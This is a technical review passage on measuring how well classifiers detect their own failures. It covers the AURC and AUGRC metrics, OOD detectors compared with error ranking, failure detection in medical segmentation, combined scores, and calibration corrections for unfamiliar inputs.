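*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC depends too heavily on the few failures with the lowest detector scores. A failure in place $i$ of the sorted list counts towards the selective risk at every $k$ from $i$ up, with a weight of $1/k$. In a list of 20 answers, a failure in first place adds 0.180 to AURC, compared with 0.033 for one in eleventh place.

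As a result, AURC can improve when a system gets worse. The table compares three invented systems, each with 20 answers sorted from most to least trusted. Lower values are better for both AURC and AUGRC, the replacement Traub and colleagues propose.

| System | Places of the failures | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| B | 10, 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
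| C | 9, 10, 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

A and B are equally accurate and have the same failure AUROC, but A's AURC is two and a half times B's. C has a lower AURC than A, even though it is less accurate and ranks its failures worse.

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, divides the accepted failures by all $n$ inputs instead of by the $k$ accepted ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}.$$

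The weight of a failure now falls in a straight line from the first place to the last. When every answer is either right or wrong, Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

The formula is exact for large test sets but slightly off with only 20 answers. The last term is the lowest value any score could achieve with that classifier, and the other term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. For the perfect OOD detector in the invented example, the sum is 0.36 × 0.916 × 0.084 + ½ × 0.084² = 0.031. Averaged over all coverage levels, 3.1% of inputs get a wrong answer that the system accepts, compared with 4.2% for a random score and 0.35% for a perfect error detector.

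Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, who had recommended AURC, with 13 scores on six datasets. Jaeger and two of his earlier co-authors took part in the new study. Changing the metric changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the system with the higher accuracy and the better ranking had the worse AURC, mainly because of four very confident failures out of 446. The images in those four cases were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can also magnify mistakes in the test set.

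Selective risk is still the right measure once someone has chosen a threshold, because it gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Averaging it over thresholds, including ones that accept only a few answers, causes the problem. If a system will never run below 80% coverage, for instance, the tester can restrict the average to coverage levels of 80% and above, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this.

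### Why a good OOD detector can rank errors badly

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet. The classifiers differed mainly in training method. The eight OOD sets ranged from objects that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. Besides the usual OOD AUROC, the researchers measured how well each detector separated correct from wrong answers on ID images alone. They also measured how well it separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for three detectors.

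| Detector | Correct vs wrong ID answers | Correct ID answers vs OOD images | Wrong ID answers vs OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

GRAM separated OOD images from ID images well, but its failure AUROC on ID images was no better than guessing. GRAM checks whether the network's internal activity stays within the range seen in training for the predicted class. If the network calls a husky a malamute, that activity probably stays within the usual range for malamutes, because the image is still an ordinary photograph of a sled dog. The MSP alarm score, by contrast, rises when the network divides its probability between classes, as it may well do between two similar breeds, and the network is most likely to get such images wrong. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern across the other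 detectors. Scores computed from the outputs alone depended most on whether the answer was correct, while several that used richer features hardly depended on it.

MSP's link to correctness lowers its performance on an OOD benchmark, because it often gives high OOD scores to misclassified ID images as well as to OOD images. For a classifier that is 75% accurate, MSP's overall OOD AUROC works out at about 85%, compared with 88% for nearest neighbours and 90% for GRAM. But an error detector does not need to distinguish misclassified ID images from images of new classes, since both are failures.

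We can work out the failure AUROC for a mixture of the two from the table. If a share $w$ of all failures are OOD images and the rest are mistakes on ID images, then

$$\text{AUROC}_f = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs OOD}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs wrong}}.$$

With equal shares, this gives 87.7% for MSP, 76.1% for nearest neighbours and 69.9% for GRAM, the reverse of their order on the OOD benchmark. MSP ranks first for any value of $w$ because it has the highest figure in both relevant columns.

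These are averages, and individual classifiers can behave differently. On classifiers trained with MixUp or CutMix, which blend pairs of training images, all the detectors separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images about as well as from misclassified ones, so even MSP lost much of its usual dependence on whether the answer was correct. The tester therefore has to measure failure AUROC on the model that will be used.

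### Comparisons under several kinds of shift

Krumpl and colleagues used only new classes as OOD data, so they did not test how well the scores rank errors on known classes under changed conditions. Jaeger and colleagues had tested this in 2022, on six datasets that included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Depending on the dataset, they tested the classifiers on ordinary images, subgroups missing from the training data, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes. They compared scores from four research fields that until then had mostly used separate tests: OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (models that may decline to answer) and uncertainty estimation.

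The table shows AURC as a percentage for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In the tests with new classes, the researchers left out the classifier's errors on familiar images.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| With new classes from CIFAR-100 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| With new classes from TinyImageNet | 20.8 | 18.5 |
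| With house numbers | 40.4 | 41.0 |

Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on two of the three sets of new classes. It did worse when the classes were familiar, including on corrupted images. The difference was larger for tissue slides from a subgroup missing from training, with an AURC of 9.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 6.3% for confidence. The order of the scores often changed under AUGRC, so a small difference in AURC is not a good reason to choose one score over another.

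In the same year, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker studied medical images in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* cites their results and those of Jaeger and colleagues as evidence that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve failure detection.

### Medical scans

Medical benchmarks also report very high OOD AUROCs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compares detectors on several kinds of medical image, and in one of its benchmarks the nearest-neighbour detector averaged an AUROC of 97.7% on near-OOD scans and 100% on far-OOD scans. GRAM's results on ImageNet show that such figures can't be used in place of a failure AUROC.

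Much of the recent work on failures in medical imaging concerns segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour by labelling every pixel of a scan, or every voxel in a 3D scan. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the regions outlined by the model and the expert, divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

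An outline can be partly right, so the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which introduces a model for CT and MRI scans, sets the threshold at a Dice score of 0.7 and repeats the analysis at 0.5. With a threshold, failure AUROC works as before. The tester can instead keep the degree of failure by setting $r_{(i)}$ in the AURC or AUGRC formula to one minus the Dice score.

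Some failures have no score. The detector in *IMPACT-Seg* averages the model's uncertainty over the predicted structure, which is impossible if the model missed the structure entirely. *IMPACT-Seg* excludes these cases from the AUROC and reports them separately as undetectable. That is sensible, but a high AUROC then has to be read together with the number of missed structures, which are among the worst segmentation failures. A simple rule that flags any scan where an expected organ is missing from the prediction might catch some of them.

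A score that identifies the misclassified pixels within a scan will not necessarily identify the scans with the worst segmentations, and reviewers usually have to decide which scans to open. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) credits Zenk and colleagues with showing how much depends on the way voxel-level confidence is combined into one score per case.

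*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests a pixel-level uncertainty score on images degraded by noise, blur and reduced resolution. The degradation lowered the segmentation's mean Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186 and the uncertainty score's AUROC for finding wrong pixels from 0.765 to 0.655. The paper concludes that the uncertainty score declined much less than the segmentation, by 14% compared with 75%. However, random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and measured from that baseline the uncertainty score declined by about 42%, which is still less than the segmentation did. Having a person review the most uncertain pixels removed 45.6% of the errors on clean images, but only 25.0% on heavily degraded ones. The paper recommends flagging whole images for review, instead of individual pixels, once the AUROC drops below about 0.70.

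### Ranking cases or ranking hospitals

A score can also look good because it reflects where a scan came from. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained a model to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one site and tested it on 86 scans from five others. The mean Dice score at those five sites ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. They compared several scores, most of which measured the distance between a new case and the training cases. Some of these used features of the whole image, while others used the shape of the predicted outline or image features taken mainly from inside it.

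They measured excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest AURC that any ranking of the same cases could achieve. They computed it for all the scans together, and also for each site separately, averaging the results over the sites. Lower values are better, and the table gives them multiplied by 100.

| What the score compares with the training cases | All sites together | Within sites |
|---|---|---|
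| Whole image, hand-designed features | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Whole image, neural network features | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Area of the outline, neural network features | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Both whole-image scores did better when the researchers pooled the sites, partly because the scores separated easy sites from hard ones. They were much worse at identifying which scans at a given site had gone wrong. With the sites pooled, the shape score was also clearly better than the neural network score based on the area of the outline, but within sites there was no reliable difference between them.

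The perfect OOD detector in the invented example is an extreme case of this. Its failure AUROC is 0.64 over all inputs, but 0.5 among the familiar inputs alone and among the shifted inputs alone. It beats chance overall only because the shifted group has a higher error rate.

That advantage helps a team that reviews scans from many hospitals, because the team can use the score to decide which hospitals to check first. It is of little use to a radiologist at a single hospital, where every scan looks about equally unfamiliar. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both results, and the same advice applies to any test set that mixes groups with different error rates. Pooling also gives large groups more influence on the result. In a second experiment, on the hippocampus, 270 of the 320 cases came from one of the two test sites, so the pooled figure mostly reflected that site.

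The prostate results also suggest how to build a better score. Using the same neural network, the researchers cut the within-site excess AURC from 7.3 to 3.0 by marking the predicted outline on the image and giving more weight to features inside it. This made the score depend on the predicted outline as well as on how familiar the whole scan looked. The test was small, with as few as 12 scans at some sites, and the confidence intervals are wide. The same change helped less on the hippocampus, where it lowered the excess AURC from 2.9 to 2.2, partly because scans from the two sites looked alike.

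### Combining two scores

Confidence is good at finding errors on familiar inputs, and feature-based scores can find unfamiliar inputs that the model is confident about. SIRC, from Xia and Bouganis's *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), uses both by merging a confidence score with a second score into a single number, so the system still needs only one threshold.

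*From Misclassifications to Outliers* tested SIRC on a CIFAR-100 classifier, with images of new classes mixed into the test set. The best of four versions lowered AURC from 0.203 to 0.198 on near-OOD data and from 0.368 to 0.350 on far-OOD data. On ImageNet, with a different network, all four versions did slightly worse than confidence alone.

The paper's own proposal is to keep the two scores separate and give each a threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the model is confident enough and the input looks familiar enough. To evaluate such a pair, the researchers adapt the F1 score. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system both accepts and answers correctly. For thresholds $t_1$ and $t_2$, the double-scoring F1, or DS-F1, is

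$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2} \frac{2\,P(t_1,t_2)\,R(t_1,t_2)}{P(t_1,t_2)+R(t_1,t_2)}.$$

Recall cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, which was 77.3% on CIFAR-100, so even a pair of scores that caught every failure and rejected no correct answers would reach an F1 of only 87.2%. The table compares each score alone with its pairing with MSP, in per cent.

| Score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with MSP | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with MSP |
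|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.42 | – | 57.03 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.10 | 67.67 | 57.47 | 58.26 |
| ReAct | 66.32 | 67.43 | 58.03 | 58.44 |
| GRAM | 53.23 | 67.42 | 46.09 | 59.16 |

Combining with the best second score raised F1 from 67.42 to 67.67 on near-OOD data and from 57.03 to 59.16 on far-OOD data. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score, achieved about half of the far-OOD gain by itself, reaching 58.03. The near-OOD and far-OOD columns are not comparable because F1 depends on how many OOD images the test set contains.

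GRAM had the lowest F1 when used alone, but on far-OOD data it was the best score to combine with confidence. This fits the results of Krumpl and colleagues. MSP can find the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, which GRAM cannot, so GRAM only has to add information about unfamiliar inputs. A tester who chose the second score by its failure AUROC alone would have discarded GRAM.

These gains may be overstated, because DS-F1 uses the thresholds that turn out best on the test data. Either threshold can be set so loosely that it rejects nothing, so DS-F1 can never be lower than the F1 of either score alone. Even a second score made of random numbers would probably raise it slightly by chance. A gain of 0.25 points is therefore weak evidence that the second score helps. In a separate test with thresholds fixed in advance on other data, two scores still did better than one.

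A companion measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage (here, the share of ID inputs accepted) and averages these values. Adding GRAM to confidence lowered DS-AURC from 0.368 to 0.313 on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, adding nearest neighbours lowered it only from 0.202 to 0.197. DS-AURC is even more optimistic than DS-F1, because it chooses a new pair of thresholds on the test data at every level of coverage instead of a single best pair.

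Improving the classifier helped more than adding a second score. The researchers also trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with SURE+, which combines stronger image alterations with methods that stabilize training. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, and confidence alone reached an F1 of 70.67 on near-OOD data and 61.35 on far-OOD data. Adding the best second score raised the near-OOD F1 only to 70.76, but adding GRAM raised the far-OOD F1 to 64.76.

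## Measuring and correcting overconfidence on alarmed inputs

A detector score can rank errors well and still add no information beyond the model's own confidence, because the model may already be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The tester therefore has to check whether the model makes more errors on alarmed inputs than its confidence implies, as well as whether it makes more errors on them than on other inputs. Only an excess over what the confidence implies suggests that the alarm gives users information they cannot get from the confidence.

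In the running example, suppose the model's mean confidence is 0.85 on the 1,000 alarmed inputs and 0.95 on the others.

| Inputs | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 9,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1 point |
| Alarm | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15 points |
| All | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.916 | 2.4 points |

The model's confidence implies 150 errors on the alarmed inputs, but it makes 300. Pooling the alarmed inputs with the rest hides most of this overconfidence, because nine in ten inputs raise no alarm, and the model's confidence on those is nearly right.

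Now suppose a second detector flags a different 1,000 inputs in the same test set, and the model's mean confidence and accuracy on them are both 0.70. This detector also catches 300 of the 840 errors, so its failure AUROC is 0.64, the same as the first detector's, and a ranking test alone would score the two equally. But a mean confidence of 0.70 already implies 300 errors on these inputs, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

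### The gap by score group

To measure the gap, the tester sorts the labelled inputs by detector score and cuts the list into groups of equal size, such as tenths. If a threshold already exists, the alarmed inputs can form a group of their own. For each input, let $c_i$ be the confidence and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gap in a group of $n$ inputs, with its approximate 95% interval, is

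$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt n}, \qquad d_i = c_i - a_i.$$

If all 1,000 alarmed inputs in the example have a confidence of 0.85, the interval for the 15-point gap runs from 12 to 18 points. With 100 alarmed inputs it would run from 6 to 24 points, and with 25 it would include zero. The true uncertainty is larger when some inputs are related, such as several scans of one patient. The tester should then bootstrap whole patients instead of single scans.

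Inputs from new classes need a separate group. The model's accuracy on them is zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the mean confidence. If they were mixed with known classes, the measured gap would depend on how many of them the test set contained.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor substitute for the signed gap because it is biased upward in small groups. It ignores the sign of the difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so chance deviations in either direction add to the total. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model receives 50 alarmed inputs, ten each at confidence 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With ten answers per bin, accuracy typically differs from confidence by about 0.1, and the expected ECE is 0.10. With 9,000 inputs spread over the same bins, the expected ECE is below 0.01. The alarmed group would look more than ten times worse calibrated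 just because it is small. The signed gap has an expected value of zero in both groups, because deviations in opposite directions cancel.

A tester who still wants to report ECE can estimate the bias by simulating right and wrong answers many times at the rates the confidences imply and computing the ECE each time.

Over a whole test set, ECE can also be too low. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model with a confidence of 0.7 on every input. The model gets 90% right on the half of the inputs that lie close to other data and 50% right on the half that lie far from it. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero, even though confidence is 20 points too low on the first half and 20 points too high on the second. Their alternative measure, PIECE, compares accuracy with confidence within groups of inputs that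 have similar confidence and distance, and equals 0.2 here. In theory, PIECE is never lower than ECE. In practice, its smaller groups also make the upward bias worse.

The gap also depends on the quality of the labels. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other. They built an ideal predictor that gave each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Judged against the majority label, this predictor was always right, but its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a trained network. It looked underconfident because its confidence reflected the disagreement among annotators. If alarmed inputs are more ambiguous than the rest, the same effect can hide real overconfidence among them. One remedy is to collect several labels for each input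 and let $a_i$ be the share of annotators who agree with the model, which makes the ideal predictor's gap zero.

### Comparing inputs with the same confidence

Even a precisely measured 15-point gap does not prove that the alarm adds information. The model might be overconfident whenever its confidence is around 0.85, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If most alarmed inputs have that confidence, they will show a gap unrelated to their unfamiliarity, and a correction based on confidence alone would remove it.

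A regression of correctness on confidence and detector score separates the two explanations. If $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct, $c$ the confidence and $s$ the detector score, a logistic version is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \gamma s.$$

If a model is calibrated and its detector adds no information beyond the model's confidence, then $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. Miscalibration that depends only on confidence changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A negative $\gamma$ means that, among answers with equal confidence, those on less familiar inputs are correct less often.

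The four averages in the example are not enough to estimate $\gamma$. Let $s$ be 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, and suppose every input has its group's mean confidence. The values $\alpha = -0.19$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.69$ fit the data exactly and imply that an alarm halves the odds of a correct answer. But $\alpha = -1.88$, $\beta = 1.57$ and $\gamma = 0$ fit equally well and imply that the alarm adds nothing to what confidence already predicts. For unalarmed inputs with a confidence of 0.85, the first set of values predicts 82% accuracy and the second predicts 70%, the same as for alarmed inputs. The test therefore needs alarmed and unalarmed inputs whose confidences overlap.

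This is why the maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot serve as an independent check on confidence. The MSP score is one minus the confidence, so all inputs with a confidence of 0.85 have the same score, 0.15, and the score cannot separate them. Grouping inputs by MSP is the same as grouping them by confidence. A gap in the highest-scoring group shows that the model is overconfident when it is unsure, which is useful for recalibration but is not evidence about unfamiliarity.

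Adding MSP to the regression can even mislead. If the true relation between confidence and correctness is curved, MSP, as a second copy of the confidence, may pick up the curvature and appear to matter. Any score that closely follows confidence carries the same risk, so it is safer to model confidence with a flexible curve or narrow bins than with a straight-line term. Energy is a partial exception among the output scores because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

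Xiong and colleagues used matching instead of regression. For each of 504 ImageNet classifiers, they measured the average distance from every validation image to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. They then paired images from the nearest fifth with images of similar confidence from the farthest fifth, and compared the accuracy of the two groups. The difference was statistically significant in more than 80% of the models, and in 72% after correcting for 504 tests. Most models were less accurate on the distant images. The difference tended to be larger in more accurate models, and larger in transformers than in convolutional networks. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, barely reduced the difference.

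The p-values are probably too small. Each side of the comparison contains 20,000 images drawn from a fifth of a 50,000-image validation set, so many images must count more than once. Still, the effect has the same direction across hundreds of models, and it appeared on ordinary validation images without any distribution shift. The models also overfitted the distant images. In sparse regions, accuracy was 32 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images, compared with 0.6 points in dense regions.

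A second group, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), found the same pattern with a different score in *Beyond Confidence*. They measured how atypical an input is with a density estimate that ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. They sorted inputs into a grid by confidence and atypicality and computed the signed gap in each cell. At similar confidence, the models were more overconfident on the more atypical inputs.

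Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved a version of this for logistic regression. They assumed that the inputs are Gaussian, the logistic model is correct, the true coefficients are small and there is enough training data for the number of features. Under these assumptions, the fitted model is overconfident, more so in groups of inputs farther from the centre, and the effect grows as the training set shrinks. Overconfidence on unusual inputs therefore does not require a neural network or a wrong model. The theorem explains why the gap grows with distance, but it averages over all confidence levels within a group. The evidence that the gap also grows among inputs with equal confidence comes from the grid.

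The extra information matters most for confident answers, since people are least likely to check those. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) looked for wrong answers given with at least 0.90 confidence on seven two-class tabular datasets. Besides confidence, it used an input's distance from the training data, agreement among its neighbours' labels, and the stability of the prediction when the input was mixed with 10% to 30% of a neighbour. It then counted the confident errors among the top-ranked 20% of inputs. On some datasets, ranking with the extra signals caught far more of these errors than the best existing method, while ranking by confidence alone caught few. On others, the benefit was small or depended on the classifier, or there were too few confident errors to measure it. The most useful signal also varied, so the regression needs to be rerun for each new model and dataset.

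### Does good OOD detection go with good calibration?

Researchers long studied OOD detection and calibration under shift on different data. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) observed that detection work concentrated on new classes, and calibration work on known classes in changed conditions. The best-known early study of calibration under shift, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), found that even methods that build uncertainty into training become miscalibrated under shift, as *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) reports.

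Tian and colleagues argued that out-of-distribution detection and calibration under shift share a goal, because confidence should fall whenever the input distribution changes. Each logit is the length of the feature vector multiplied by a term that depends on the vector's angle to a class's weights. They expected changed conditions to shorten the vector and new classes to make the angles less distinct. They trained a network to be sensitive to both, and reported strong detection, with calibration on shifted data that matched the best existing methods. One method can therefore do well at both tasks, but a method chosen for detection may still be poorly calibrated.

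In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all built on the same network architecture. They scored each method on OOD detection, which here meant telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones, and on other tasks such as ranking errors, abstaining well and stating calibrated probabilities. Across methods, scores on the other tasks all correlated with one another to some extent, but not with scores on OOD detection. Mahalanobis distance was the best detector, yet it could not separate right from wrong answers on clean images. They had also tuned it on the same strength of corruption used in the detection test, and its advantage disappeared one level higher.

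Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the network's weights are, ranked errors no better than an ordinary network. However, they had a much lower ECE, meaning that their probabilities matched their actual accuracy more closely. Both methods use held-out labelled data to adjust the probabilities, and a good ranking does not require that adjustment.

Calibration under shift depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet, the methods' ECE stayed about the same under the mildest corruption, and their ability to rank errors hardly changed even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, both got worse. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider variety of images may explain the difference. They report ECE only for the mildest corruption, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about calibration under severe shifts.

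Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied methods that estimate unfamiliarity in a single pass through the network. Because most of these methods do not produce a probability, they use "calibration" to mean the ability to rank errors, so the figures below are what this report calls failure AUROCs. One method, DDU, scores an input by its density under Gaussians fitted to the features, much as the Mahalanobis detector does. SNGP also trains the features to preserve distances between inputs, but takes its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. The ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

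| Test data | Softmax entropy | DDU | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.782 | 0.673 | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.788 | 0.824 |
| Street photographs, corrupted | 0.815 | 0.731 | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| Simulated driving, changing light and rain | 0.854 | 0.467 | 0.853 | 0.863 |

The density-based score did worse than the network's own softmax entropy on all four tests, although such methods were competitive at OOD detection. In the simulated driving scenes it did worse than chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features carry much information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, and that density alone doesn't depend on the prediction. SNGP did better than softmax entropy on three tests and tied on the fourth.

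A correction could still be useful despite these AUROCs, because a weak score can have a negative $\gamma$ in the regression if it identifies a few errors that the confidence does not reflect. *OmniPilot* (2026), for example, predicts how fast language models will run on different hardware and gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true speed. For five set-ups outside the measured conditions, the errors were 24% to 46%, compared with about 6% inside them, and none of the ranges contained the true speed. A signal based on distance from earlier measurements flagged all five, so it added information that the ranges lacked. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

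*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that a shift that made the task easier could improve calibration, while both accuracy and calibration got worse on a more complex set of traffic scenes. An out-of-distribution detector that responds only to unfamiliarity would raise an alarm in both cases.

Some reliability signals remain useful when calibration is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration error rose greatly on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects and on microscope images of cells. Accuracy predictions based on how often several models agreed still had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.93 on the renderings and 0.98 on the cell images, where calibration was worse. A signal can therefore rank cases by accuracy even when the stated probabilities are far off, but it has to be converted into a probability before it is used as one.

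### Correcting confidence with the detector score

*CondUQ* (2026) points out that a score such as distance to the training data does not correspond to any known size of error. The tester needs labelled outcomes to turn the score into a correction.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, does not use the score. It divides every input's logits by one constant chosen on held-out ID data. In the running example, lowering every confidence by the pooled gap of 2.4 points would leave the alarmed inputs overconfident by 12.6 points and make the others underconfident by 1.4. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that typical and atypical inputs need different temperatures.

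Xiong and colleagues propose a correction called Bin-Mean-Shift that follows directly from the gap. They sort inputs into bins by confidence and distance together, and move each confidence part of the way towards the accuracy of its bin:

$$c' = c + \lambda\,(\text{accuracy of bin} - \text{mean confidence of bin}).$$

With the default of $\lambda = 0.5$, a confidence of 0.85 in a bin with 70% accuracy becomes 0.775. Moving confidence all the way to the bin's accuracy would remove the gap in the data used for fitting, but accuracies in small bins are unreliable, and a smaller step limits the damage from chance results.

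For continuous confidences they use a second version, which estimates how correct and wrong answers are distributed over confidence and distance. On a set of wildlife photographs with many rare species, adding it to temperature scaling lowered ECE from 2.0% to 0.7% and PIECE from 2.3% to 1.4%. They also fitted corrections on one set of sentence pairs and tested them on text from other sources. There, PIECE after temperature scaling improved less, from 3.0% to 2.8%. Adding Bin-Mean-Shift to isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy, made both ECE and PIECE slightly worse.

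### Density-aware calibration

Tomani and colleagues let the temperature vary smoothly with the input. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), starts with the distance to the $k$-th nearest training input, as in the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, but measures it in several layers of the network. If $d_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$, the temperature for input $x$ is

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, d_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0.$$

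DAC divides the logits by a temperature $S(x)$ before applying softmax. The temperature is higher for distant inputs, which spreads their probability more evenly over the classes. The order of the logits stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

The earlier classifier has logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and toad. If DAC uses one layer with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$, then at a distance of 0.1 the temperature is 1.2 and the confidence in "cat" is 0.79. At a distance of 0.8 the temperature is 2.6 and the confidence is 0.56. Without DAC, the confidence would be 0.84 at both distances.

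Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on held-out ID data by minimising the squared error between the corrected probabilities and the correct labels. They do not allow negative weights, which would increase confidence on outliers. They then apply an ordinary calibration method, such as temperature scaling, to the corrected logits. Neither step uses shifted data. DAC learns how errors increase with distance among ordinary inputs and assumes that the relation continues farther out.

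They tested 12 networks on clean images and on images with 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the mean ECE, in per cent, for five of the networks. The calibration method here is ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with two other versions.

| Network and data | Uncalibrated | Standard calibration | With DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.39 |
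| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.48 |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 13.28 | 6.34 | 3.87 |
| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.71 | 6.56 | 3.98 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.34 |

DAC lowered the mean ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and calibration method. The exception was a DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR-100 and combined with a flexible neural calibration method, where ECE rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. In a few other combinations the change was negligible. The improvement was usually largest on the most heavily corrupted images, and DAC made little difference on clean images.

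The Brier score improved much less than ECE. For the DenseNet169, it fell by 1%, from 0.651 to 0.644, while ECE fell by 39%. The Brier score also includes refinement error, which probably accounts for most of the loss under corruption. DAC corrects the stated probability without making the classifier better at recognising corrupted images.

DAC also had little effect on new classes. Tomani and colleagues measured how well the same network's confidence separated ImageNet images from photographs of 200 classes absent from ImageNet. Adding DAC to ensemble temperature scaling raised the OOD AUROC from 84.7% to 85.5%. No temperature can lower confidence below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so some overconfidence on new classes must remain.

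### Query2Uncertainty

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 3D object detectors for self-driving cars. These models use cameras or lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to draw a box around each object. For each box, they output a class, a confidence, and an uncertainty about position, size and direction.

The network represents each possible object by a list of 256 numbers, called a query. The researchers collected the queries that had correctly matched an object in the training data, and fitted a normalizing flow to those of each class. A normalizing flow is a generative model that gives a probability density for any input. At test time, they compute the log-density of each query, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and compare it with the average on held-out data. If $u$ is the resulting deviation in standard units, the temperature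 is

$$T(u) = T_0\,\bigl(1 + b \tanh(m u)\bigr).$$

The held-out data determine $T_0$ and $m$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the constant $b$ limits the correction. With $b = 0.3$, even an extremely unfamiliar object could raise the temperature by at most 30%. DAC has no such separate limit. A similar formula adjusts the stated variance of each box measurement. The researchers also built density-aware versions of two other calibration methods, one of them isotonic regression, which they applied to a weighted sum of confidence and density.

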